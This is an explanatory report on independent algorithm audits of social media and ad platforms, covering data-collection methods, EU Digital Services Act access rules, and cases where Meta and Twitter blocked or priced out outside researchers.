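# Why platforms block outside audits, and whether the law should require access

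## What an outside audit needs from a platform

Social networks, search engines and advertising systems choose what each user sees by ordering posts, ranking search results and picking ads. An algorithm audit tests how such a system makes these choices, often to check for discrimination or political slant. It is an outside audit if the platform neither hired nor controls the auditors. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, call such audits "adversarial", meaning only that the company did not commission the work and may not like the result.

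Audits that use undercover testers are older than the internet. In the early 1970s, researchers in the United States sent pairs of observers, some white and some from an ethnic minority, to 25 apartment houses with flats to let. Every pair gave the same backstory. The white pairs were told 80% of the time that a flat was available, the minority pairs less than half the time. The landlords did not know they were being studied and had no easy way to spot the testers. Testers on a platform are much easier to spot because they have to use its accounts and software, and they have to do so under a contract that the platform wrote.

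Academics, campaign groups and newsrooms run outside audits. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, was among the first to show that Facebook's advertising tools let employers and landlords exclude people by age, race or gender.

Companies also pay for audits of themselves. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms, places the heaviest duties on those with more than 45 million users in the EU, and requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. It also gives researchers two kinds of access to data for studying "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes both. Researchers can use public-data access, under Article 40(12), to ask a platform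 for data that is already publicly accessible on it. For vetted access, under Article 40(4), a national regulator approves the researchers and the platform must give them non-public data.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first of the resulting reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firms EY and KPMG worked much as they would in a financial audit, inspecting documents and settings and interviewing managers. The DSA bans ads based on profiling for users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted whatever age users stated. For YouTube, it wrote that the company sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence on every change to TikTok's recommender, which made TikTok look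 worse than platforms whose auditors admitted no such gap. The paper covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may hold more. Hired auditors get staff interviews and internal documents that outsiders never see, but they often end up checking the company's account of its system instead of testing the system itself, as an outside auditor does.

### Targeting and delivery

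In September 2021 the campaign group Global Witness placed Facebook ads for real job vacancies, including one for mechanics. According to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*, the group specified only that viewers be adults in the UK. Of the people Facebook showed the mechanic ad to, 96% were men.

Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, which here was every adult in the country. Delivery is the platform's algorithmic choice of who in that audience actually sees it, and the skew toward men arose at this stage.

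On Facebook, delivery works through an auction. Each time there is a chance to show someone an ad, Meta compares all the ads that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad. Advertisers generally just set a budget, and Meta enters the bids for them.

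Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta bids £1 to show the mechanic ad to a man and £1 to show it to a woman. It predicts a 4% chance that he clicks and a 1% chance that she does, and it gives the ad a quality score of 0.01. The ad is worth 0.05 in his auction and 0.02 in hers. Against a rival ad worth 0.03, it wins his auction and loses hers, even though nobody asked for it to be shown to men.

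Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in", which fits this explanation. Predicted interest is not the only possible cause, though. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) points out that other advertisers may be bidding more for women, in which case an ad with a small budget would tend to be shown to men, who cost less to reach. Two European rights bodies have nonetheless held Meta responsible for the outcome. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook reinforced gender stereotypes in its job ads (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, 2025). That October, the French rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, a ruling that Meta rejects (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

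Delivery data records all this. For the mechanic ad, it would include the number of men and women in the permitted audience who were using Facebook at the time, and how often each group saw the ad. It would also include an entry for every auction the ad entered, listing Meta's bid, the predicted action rate, the quality score, the value of the winning ad and the price. An auditor could then check whether Meta had predicted fewer clicks from women or whether women had cost more to reach.

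Meta does not report bids or the cost of reaching each user, even to the advertiser who pays. It gives limited delivery data to Guidehouse, a firm that checks its housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. Guidehouse receives totals by demographic group for each housing ad with at least 300 views, but no cost data. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Meta also supplies the figures, and Guidehouse runs no test ads of its own.

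### Five ways to collect evidence

The official way for outsiders to get a platform's data is through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program request that data. It works well for studying what people post. For example, a researcher can collect thousands of public posts about an election and follow them for months. An API is much less useful for finding out which users saw which of those posts.

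A research API does not return everything either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and another on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. They recorded over 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for them through the research APIs, which returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. The Instagram figure is out of date because the API then left out accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since cut the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. The study also used just two accounts, both steered towards politics. A more persistent gap is in the information attached to each post. Instagram withholds from researchers some fields that it sends to an ordinary browser, including some whose names suggest fact-checking labels and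 limits on sharing.

A platform can make its API too expensive to use, reject applicants or shut the API down. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, and its paid version cost from $100 a month for 10,000 posts to $5,000 a month for a million, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. *When Research APIs Close the Door*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes how TikTok rejected the institute twice in 18 months, the second time over a tax status that the published criteria did not mention.

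Researchers can scrape a platform, or automatically collect what it displays, without applying for access. A program loads pages as a browser would and copies them. Each copy shows the page as one visitor sees it, with no record of who else saw the same thing, and scraping often happens after some content has disappeared. A week after their TikTok account stopped collecting, Bekavac and Mayer found that 23% of the posts it had received were no longer online, including 46% of the political posts.

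Platforms mostly fight scraping through their terms of service. TikTok's terms allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but banned it for any purpose by the end of 2022. Such bans are not always aimed at researchers. Urman and colleagues report that a representative of a large platform got in touch about a study that had broken its terms. The representative said the company had no objection to researchers but would keep the clause because competitors might scrape for profit. In the EU, Article 40(12) may override such clauses. Verfassungsblog (2025) interprets it as giving researchers a right to scrape what platforms display publicly.

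In data donation, volunteers share what a platform shows them with researchers, often through a browser extension that copies each post and ad as it appears. It is the only method here that captures real users' feeds. But the volunteers choose to take part, so they may not be typical users. Platforms can also close the accounts involved or threaten legal action. Meta made legal threats against New York University researchers who had built a tool to expose how political ads were targeted, and against AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, which dropped a study of Instagram as a result.

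Test accounts, or sock puppets, can also show what the same person would have seen as a man rather than a woman, or at 15 rather than 40, which a volunteer's feed cannot. Researchers set up two or more accounts that differ in one trait, have a program scroll and click for each, and compare the feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) puts AI agents in charge of the accounts, and each agent reasons about a post before reacting to it.

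A fictitious account that watches only campaign videos for 200 hours does not behave much like a person, so its feed may not be much like a person's. Auditors also cannot tell from it how many real users get the same treatment. In March 2020, a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime, in a case brought by Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan. The ruling does not stop a platform from closing the accounts or threatening to sue.

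Auditors can test how a platform delivers ads by buying ads themselves. Global Witness did this, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann did it with more controls in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They simultaneously ran ads for delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. The jobs require similar qualifications and the ads had the same targeting, so a gender gap between the two audiences would suggest that the platform caused it. They found a gap on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

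Such a test covers only the auditor's own ads, and it depends on what the platform chooses to tell its customers. Facebook breaks down an ad's audience by age and gender. LinkedIn does not, so the team had to infer gender from viewers' locations, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 43% of viewers. The experiments cost close to $5,000. To study a real campaign, an auditor needs the advertiser's help. Corpus and Koenecke got it from a US state agency, and found that Google had shown the agency's small-business ads disproportionately to users it labelled male. Google bans the use of its ad system for research without its permission.

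| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How the platform can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Public posts, in bulk and over time | Who saw a post; whatever the platform leaves out | Refuse applicants, raise the price, close the API |
| Scraping | What a page displays to one visitor | Other people's feeds; posts already gone | Ban it in the terms, require a login, threaten to sue |
| Data donation | What real people see, ads included | People who did not volunteer; cause and effect | Close accounts, break the extension, threaten to sue |
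| Test accounts | How a feed changes when one trait changes | Whether real users get the same feed | Detect and close the accounts |
| Buying ads | Who sees the auditor's own ad | Other ads, unpaid posts, bids and predictions | Reject the ad, ban research use, trim the audience report |

None of these methods examines the system itself, so an auditor can often establish that a platform favours something without learning why. Reading the code might help, but hardly anyone gets the chance. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a review of 176 audit studies, only one of which had inspected source code. Unlike most large platforms, X has published much of its recommender, some 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced this code backwards from the user's timeline and at 13 points reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Most of these gaps were in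 the code that filters and ranks posts, which auditors most want to read. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

The platform holds the code and the records, writes the contract, and can close the accounts. Most outside audits go ahead because the platform tolerates them, but it rarely says so in writing. A co-author of the "right to audit" paper asked a large platform whether automated collection was acceptable, and the platform said yes. The author then asked for a confirmation to show a journal. The platform agreed at first, but the author was later told that the legal department had advised against issuing one.

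## Audits that platforms have blocked

Platforms can block outside audits whenever they like, and Facebook and Twitter have done so in at least five well-documented cases since 2019. Three cases involved audits that relied on data volunteers donated through browser extensions. In the other two, the company closed its own data service or priced it out of reach, ending many outside projects at once. Four of the five cases concern Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in October 2021.

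### ProPublica's ad collector, 2019

In 2017 ProPublica began building a public database of the political ads on Facebook and the groups that advertisers were paying to reach. Facebook users could already find out why they were seeing an ad by opening a menu in its corner and clicking "Why am I seeing this?" ProPublica's browser extension, the Political Ad Collector, did this automatically whenever one of its more than 16,000 volunteers scrolled past a political ad, and copied Facebook's explanation along with the ad's text and picture. It collected more than 100,000 ads. The Markup, another American newsroom, later wrote that reporters in Germany had used the tool to find political ads whose origin nobody could trace. In the United States, ProPublica found supposedly political ads that were scams and carried malware.

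Facebook had broken the extension before, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Blocks Ad Transparency Tools*. The extension recognised ads by the word "Sponsored", which every ad has to carry. In 2018 Facebook added invisible letters to that word, so people still saw "Sponsored" but programs read "SpSonSsoSredS". Later it added invisible "Sponsored" labels to posts from friends. ProPublica acknowledged that Facebook probably meant some of this to defeat ad blockers.

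Facebook made a narrower change in January 2019. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person's mouse or from a program, and Facebook's site began to ignore program clicks on only the button that opened the targeting explanation. Similar tools from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the ad-tracking project Who Targets Me stopped working the same month. The new code also sent Facebook a record each time it detected such a tool.

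A Facebook spokesperson, Beth Gautier, called the change "a routine update" against ad-blocking and scraping plugins, which could expose people's information to "bad actors". Facebook had warned ProPublica the previous August, when Rob Leathern, who managed its ad products, said that the project "serves an important purpose" but that the company was going to start enforcing its terms of service. ProPublica objected that Facebook's site still accepted automated clicks to like a page, play a video or open an ad, all of which bots exploit for money or influence. Facebook replied that it fought bots by other means, and that the menu it had protected also let users hide or report an ad. That explains why the menu mattered to Facebook, but not why it needed more protection than the "like" button.

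Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, who blamed the press. He thought news outlets could hardly complain about Facebook locking out other people's data collectors after making an enormous scandal of Cambridge Analytica, in which data collected for academic research was used for political campaigning. ProPublica's president, Richard Tofel, answered that Facebook wanted to disable any tool offering more transparency about political ads "than they wish to permit".

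Facebook offered its own archive of political ads as the alternative. In January 2019 the archive covered three countries and did not disclose targeting by race, religion or party. ProPublica's extension, which Facebook had just disabled, had also been catching ads that the archive missed, from four groups in that month alone. One was an electoral reform group that was targeting supporters of Bernie Sanders. Facebook cancelled the ads after ProPublica asked about them. Facebook was also testing an API for political ads with a few participants, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Laura Edelson of New York University (NYU) complained that the API could search only by keyword, so it was of little use for finding a campaign that nobody had yet heard of.

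### The NYU Ad Observatory, 2021

Edelson and her colleague Damon McCoy took over ProPublica's project and expanded it. Their extension, Ad Observer, copied the political ads Facebook showed to consenting volunteers, along with the targeting explanations, and supplied data to a public website called Ad Observatory. Local reporters in states such as Wisconsin, Utah and Florida used the site to cover the 2020 election. Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020) reported that the project had more than 6,500 volunteers when Facebook wrote to the researchers on 16 October 2020. The company demanded that they stop using the extension and take down their earlier results.

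Facebook gave them 45 days, until after the election, and then took no drastic action for eight months. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer, together with the project's apps and pages. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts* (2021), Facebook acted hours after Edelson told it that she and McCoy were studying disinformation around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, was representing the two researchers. The timing might be coincidence, since Facebook had by then been objecting to the extension for a year.

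Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, made the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the researchers had programmed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems, and that it collected usernames, links to profiles and targeting explanations, some of them not publicly visible, as well as data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the launch, and had since offered it a data set on the targeting of 2020 election ads in a controlled research environment, which the team turned down. Clark added that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". That order, from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, grew out of a 2012 settlement over Facebook's privacy promises. The agency tightened it after Cambridge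 Analytica as part of a $5 billion settlement.

Readers took this to mean that the government had left Facebook no choice. Within two days, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Levine (2021), told Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order let Facebook make exceptions for honest research that served the public. He also complained that Facebook had publicly invoked the order without telling the agency first, a week after promising "timely, transparent communication". According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook had already backed down, telling Wired magazine that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms rather than the order itself. Facebook had written those terms in response to the order.

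Levine wrote in his letter that it was not the FTC's role to resolve disputes between Facebook and third parties. He did not tell Facebook to restore the accounts or say whether the extension had harmed anyone's privacy. The two sides disagreed on that question. In a letter to Facebook, the Office of Senator Warner (2021) said that independent researchers and the NYU team had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad and could not collect personal posts. The office asked Facebook what evidence it had that the project had exposed anyone who had not consented. Both accounts could be true if the usernames in question belonged mainly to advertisers, who had paid to be seen and whose names and page links appear inside the ad.

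### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project, 2021

AlgorithmWatch set out to study how Instagram ranks ordinary posts, rather than who pays to reach whom with ads. No platform offers a useful "why am I seeing this" button for ordinary posts. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch released a browser add-on that sent volunteers' Instagram feeds to its database, and about 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. The results suggested that Instagram favoured photos showing bare skin and that politicians reached more people when their pictures contained no text. AlgorithmWatch did not claim to have precisely audited the algorithm, and Facebook denied both findings.

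For a year Facebook only criticised the research. In May 2020 it called the work "flawed in a number of ways" without naming the flaws, and it made a similar complaint in March 2021. That May it asked for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch (2021), the company said the project broke its terms of service, which ban automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" unless the organisation resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch had designed the add-on so that Facebook could not identify the volunteers, so the organisation itself was the obvious target. It ended the project on 13 July and deleted the data, apart from anonymised copies that its media partners kept. It said a group of its size could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars.

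Besides citing its own terms, Facebook said the project breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published source code. This reply is stronger on harm than on law, because the data still reached the server before being deleted.

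The two sides also dispute whether Facebook threatened to sue. In The Verge's *Facebook shut down German research on Instagram algorithm, researchers say*, a company representative confirmed the meeting but denied any such threat, saying Facebook had contacted the group several times so that the group could comply with the terms and continue its research. The phrase "more formal engagement" is consistent with both accounts. But the project relied entirely on automated collection, which the terms banned, so the offer to continue can only have meant continuing with some other method. AlgorithmWatch did find another method for studying a different platform. With partners, it began DataSkop, a data donation project on YouTube's recommendations.

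### CrowdTangle, 2016 to 2024

Facebook itself owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts on Facebook pages were drawing the most likes, comments and shares. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded the company in the early 2010s to help online activists, then turned to publishers, who mainly used the tool to copy one another. Facebook bought CrowdTangle in November 2016, made it free and gave more newsrooms access. It covered public pages and groups on Facebook, and public content on Instagram.

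CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which stories were spreading fastest, was also good for tracking false ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) describes it as integral to some of the newsroom's work, including a series on misinformation during the pandemic. In 2020 Facebook gave election boards in every US state access so that they could spot attempts to mislead voters. Even the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on posts, used CrowdTangle when Meta would not give it data, according to Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* (2024).

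In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, set up an automated Twitter account called Facebook's Top 10, which posted a daily list of the ten links from US Facebook pages with the most engagement. Conservatives were accusing Facebook of suppressing them, but right-wing commentators topped the lists day after day. On 13 July 2021 the conservative podcaster Ben Shapiro held four of the ten places.

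Facebook executives objected that the bot measured engagement, meaning how much people react to a post, when it should have measured reach, meaning how many people see it. By reach, they said, the most popular news on Facebook was far more centrist. The objection was fair, because a post that enrages a small audience can collect more comments than one that a huge audience reads and forgets. But Facebook did not publish reach data regularly, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. Nieman Lab (2021) had looked at the feeds of 173 people and found something in between, with mainstream publishers on top and some partisan ones among them, but its author warned that the sample was too small to settle the matter.

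In July 2021, Roose reported on Facebook's internal argument over the bot. According to Nieman Lab's summary, executives checked the bot's information and found it accurate. They considered launching a rival Twitter account based on reach, and several proposed adding reach data to CrowdTangle. Silverman, who still ran CrowdTangle, replied by email that his team had already tested reach rankings, and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of those too. A reach ranking, he wrote, "isn't a total win from a comms point of view".

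The dispute was then about how much outsiders should be able to look up for themselves. Some executives wanted to keep the tool open, while others wanted Facebook to publish selected figures in its own reports, and the second group won. Brian Boland, the vice-president who had overseen CrowdTangle and argued for openness, had left the company in 2020. He told Roose that people had liked CrowdTangle's transparency "until it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like". Boland had lost the argument and was not neutral, and Roose was a party to the quarrel he was reporting, but the emails and later events fit the account well. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in the summer of 2021, and the next year the tool stopped accepting new users. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, twelve weeks before the US presidential election.

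On its help page, CrowdTangle attributed its closure to changes in technology and regulation, not to the bot, and said this would free resources for a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which Meta had designed to meet new legal duties to share data. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" because it could not measure reach. He did not mention that Meta had had years to add reach data and had chosen not to.

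More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed an open letter asking Meta to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025, but Meta refused. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly because it saw no "adequate replacement" for CrowdTangle ahead of several European elections. Meta responded by adding a CrowdTangle dashboard for each EU country but kept its August shutdown date.

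How good is the replacement? Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) presents a joint investigation that compared the two and found that on eleven key topics the library had fewer features. Researchers who had used both also gave Platformer their comparisons. The picture in the first half of 2024 was this:

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Newsrooms, researchers, campaigners and officials (no new users from 2022) | Academic and non-profit researchers, and fact-checkers approved by Meta or its partner |
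| Popularity | Likes, shares and number of comments | The same, plus views |
| Text of comments, short videos | No | Yes |
| Speed of spread | Engagement every 15 minutes | No tracking of a post over time |
| Search | Whole phrases | Single keywords |
| Export | Automatic, several times a day | Limited, inside a closed environment |

The library gave researchers better data than CrowdTangle had, but far fewer people could use it. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation estimated that CrowdTangle had tens of thousands of users. The library had several hundred in March 2024, though Clegg hoped to add a thousand fact-checkers within weeks. The University of Michigan consortium that handles applications asked API applicants for ethics board approval, signatures from their institution and evidence of technical skill. Some waited a month or more for an answer. For-profit newsrooms could not apply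 on their own and would need an academic or non-profit partner.

The restrictions on exporting data mattered as much as those on who could use the library. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, had helped Roose build his bot. He also ran a system that looked for groups of accounts sharing the same links in a coordinated way and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. The library allowed neither the bot nor this system. A Canadian project that monitors posts by politicians and news outlets lost all its Facebook coverage because its software could not extract data from the library's clean room, a closed environment that researchers can work in but not take data out of. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes how the same team switched to scraping, a more fragile method, to collect Instagram data.

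Meta has since improved the library. Bekavac and Mayer note that Meta has changed its definition of publicly accessible data several times. But even for the Instagram posts that the library returned in their test, researchers received only 42% of the data fields that Instagram sent to the user's browser.

Some newsrooms have meanwhile turned to Arbiter, a tool in which AI agents gather and analyse posts from eight or more platforms. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado and the Philippine news site Rappler began using it in 2026. Users from more than 100 organisations have registered, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026). Arbiter takes its data from APIs, academic archives and commercial scraping companies. Unlike CrowdTangle, which Meta ran, it is independent of the platforms, but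 the platforms can narrow or close the channels it depends on, as Twitter had already done.

Silverman was less gloomy about the loss of CrowdTangle than its former users were. He thought fast access for journalists and campaigners mattered more than slow academic work, and that the library served those groups badly. But European law now required platforms that had never offered anything, such as YouTube and Snapchat, to share public data with researchers, and he called losing CrowdTangle in exchange "a trade I'm actually happy with".

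### Twitter's free API, 2023

For more than a decade, Twitter was the most studied social network, though never the biggest, because it gave its data away. It opened its API in 2006, and academics could eventually collect about 10 million posts a month for free. Politicians, journalists and officials used Twitter heavily, so researchers used its data to track elections, disasters, disease outbreaks, hate speech and propaganda. Indiana University used the data to build Botometer, which estimated whether an account was a bot. Elon Musk cited Botometer when arguing about how many bots Twitter had.

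Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the following February the company announced that free access to its data would end. After several delays, it set out its prices at the end of March 2023. The basic tier, at $100 a month, gave academics a thousandth of their old free allowance, while the Enterprise tier ran from $42,000 to $210,000 a month. In May the company added a Pro tier between the two, at $5,000 a month for a million posts, and marketed it to startups rather than universities, according to Engadget's *Twitter says startups can 'experiment' with its data for $5,000 a month* (2023). Academics still needed an Enterprise contract to get as much data as they had previously received for free. Those who had used a cheap feed of a tenth of all posts lost more. According to an open letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of academics, journalists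 and campaigners, the most expensive Enterprise plan offered 80% less data than that feed at about 400 times the price.

Musk's public reason was that "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing the free API, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'*. That would be a reason to check who used it, and Twitter already had a separate scheme for academics. A former employee told Sheila Dang of Reuters that the reason was an urgent need to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover. Twitter also said it was looking at new ways to serve academia. In its letter, which Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing a big chunk of Internet research* (2023) reprints in full, the coalition complained that the company had offered no details and had not used its own academic advisory board.

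Before the prices took effect, researchers listed more than 250 projects that were at risk. In September 2023 the coalition surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. They reported 30 projects cancelled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to other platforms. Press reports often describe these as "more than 100" stopped studies, although the 27 that moved had not stopped. Another 47 projects were still going, some of them without fresh data. The coalition had sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer, so the results can't show what share of Twitter research ended. They probably understate the number of projects that ended, because many researchers never saw the survey.

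Botometer stopped working. Tim Weninger, an engineering professor at Notre Dame who tracked influence operations linked to China, said his team was "flying blind". Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who helped run the survey, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) that all research on Twitter had "effectively ended". The survey does not support that, since it found 47 projects continuing. But she made a good argument that the surviving work was less useful, because a few thousand posts a month are too few to support general claims about a platform of that size.

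In April 2026 X replaced its flat monthly prices from 2023 with payment by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Each post that a program reads now costs half a cent. Ten thousand posts cost $50, which a student could afford, but a million cost $5,000, the same as the old Pro price. X also caps these plans at 3 million posts a month, less than a third of what academics once got for free.

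### The cases nobody hears about

All five cases became public because someone able to attract public attention complained. ProPublica is a newsroom, the NYU researchers had a free-speech institute representing them and a senator's support, and Twitter's users included thousands of academics. AlgorithmWatch's case is closer to what usually happens. It ended its project in July 2021 and said nothing publicly until August, when Facebook's closing of the NYU accounts persuaded it to speak. If Facebook had left those accounts open, AlgorithmWatch's case might have stayed private. AlgorithmWatch suspected that there were others, and Facebook's reply lends this some support. A representative denied threatening the group but said that Facebook "routinely" contacts other research groups with similar concerns. Some of those groups may have found a way of working that suited everyone, while others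 may have quietly given up.

Studies that never began are harder still to count, because surveys of cancelled projects don't include them. In the coalition's 2023 survey, 104 of the 167 researchers said they worried about legal action over their data or findings. A few months earlier, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports on the platform. Fear of legal action can lead researchers to choose safer topics.

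The record also misses the audits that went smoothly, because they don't make the news, so nobody can say what fraction of audits platforms block. Nor can anyone rank companies by how often they appear in this list. Meta accounts for most of the entries partly because it once ran CrowdTangle, a tool that gave outsiders access to its data, and then closed it. A platform that had never offered such access would have had none to withdraw, and would not appear here. When CrowdTangle shut, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which opposed the decision, wrote that Meta had done much better on data access than TikTok or Musk's X.

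## What a platform gains and loses by blocking

Facebook and Twitter both blocked audits despite heavy criticism. Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) argue in *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* that the companies that control the data often have the least interest in disclosing it. In practice a platform's interests are more mixed, because openness also brings it some benefits. Most of the evidence on how companies weigh these interests comes from Meta, because leaks and lawsuits have made many of its internal documents public. Its rivals may well reason the same way, but outsiders have seen fewer of their documents.

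### What a finding can cost

On 15 September 2021, Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives to ask whether Facebook should change how it studied social issues. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported on leaked company research into Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Zuckerberg complained that the media was more likely to use such research to accuse the company of doing too little than to credit it for studying the problem, according to The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. The complaint was partly fair. One leaked finding was that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies, and a headline can easily leave out that condition.

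Zuckerberg also thought that companies faced less criticism if they looked for fewer problems. He wrote that Apple didn't seem to study any of this, which had "worked surprisingly well for them". Facebook reported more images of child sexual abuse than others did, which "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms". 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objected that Apple does not run a social network. But Zuckerberg also named YouTube, a direct competitor, which he thought was deliberately ignoring its problems. Outside audits create the same problem for platforms that allow them, because auditors study the platforms whose data they can get.

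Meta continued its research, as two of the executives who replied had wanted, but decided to move its researchers into central teams, where it could control access to sensitive work more tightly. The company told The Verge that it was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research".

The legal costs came later. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had damaged children's mental health, knew it was doing so, and had also hidden its knowledge of the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026). The penalty was $375 million, which Fortune (2026) called a tiny fraction of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025. That August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, or about 8% of a year's revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The states' investigation followed newspaper reports,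 beginning with the Journal's in 2021 (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

Jurors in these cases saw what Meta's own researchers had found. Brian Boland, the former vice-president who had argued for keeping CrowdTangle open, testified in New Mexico and in a similar trial in Los Angeles. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports him saying that the internal findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. Another court filing, quoted by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025), alleges that Meta kept quiet about a study linking its products to harm, and that one employee compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

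Courts punish a company more readily for hiding a harm it knew about than for failing to look for one. That should discourage companies from hiding what they find, but it also makes it safer not to look. An outside audit removes that protection, because a company can hardly claim it did not know about a harm that researchers have published.

### Data sales, secrets and running costs

Platforms also sell data. In 2023, Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. At that price, 50 million requests a year would cost a research project about $12,000. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta at the end of 2024. It rated commercial partners' access as "extensive" on all four, while researchers had limited access, expensive access or none. It also found that the platforms had tightened access within about six months of launching new AI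 features. Posts are valuable for training AI, so it is plausible that the two are linked, but platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to a launch.

Extra income is a good reason for a platform to end free access for everyone, as Twitter did, because companies that had been using the data for free might pay. It is a weaker reason to charge academics the same price, since few of them could have paid it. A platform loses money on free academic access mainly if researchers pass the data on or companies pose as researchers.

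Platforms also want to keep their ranking and enforcement methods secret, both from rivals who might copy them and from people who might game them. In late 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in stories reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents showed that Meta banned an advertiser for fraud only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain. A scammer who knew how the systems calculated that certainty could try to stay below 95%. The threshold was also embarrassing, because Meta kept selling ads, at higher prices, to customers it thought were probably scammers. Secrecy protected Meta from both scammers and critics, and an outsider could not have told which protection mattered more to the company.

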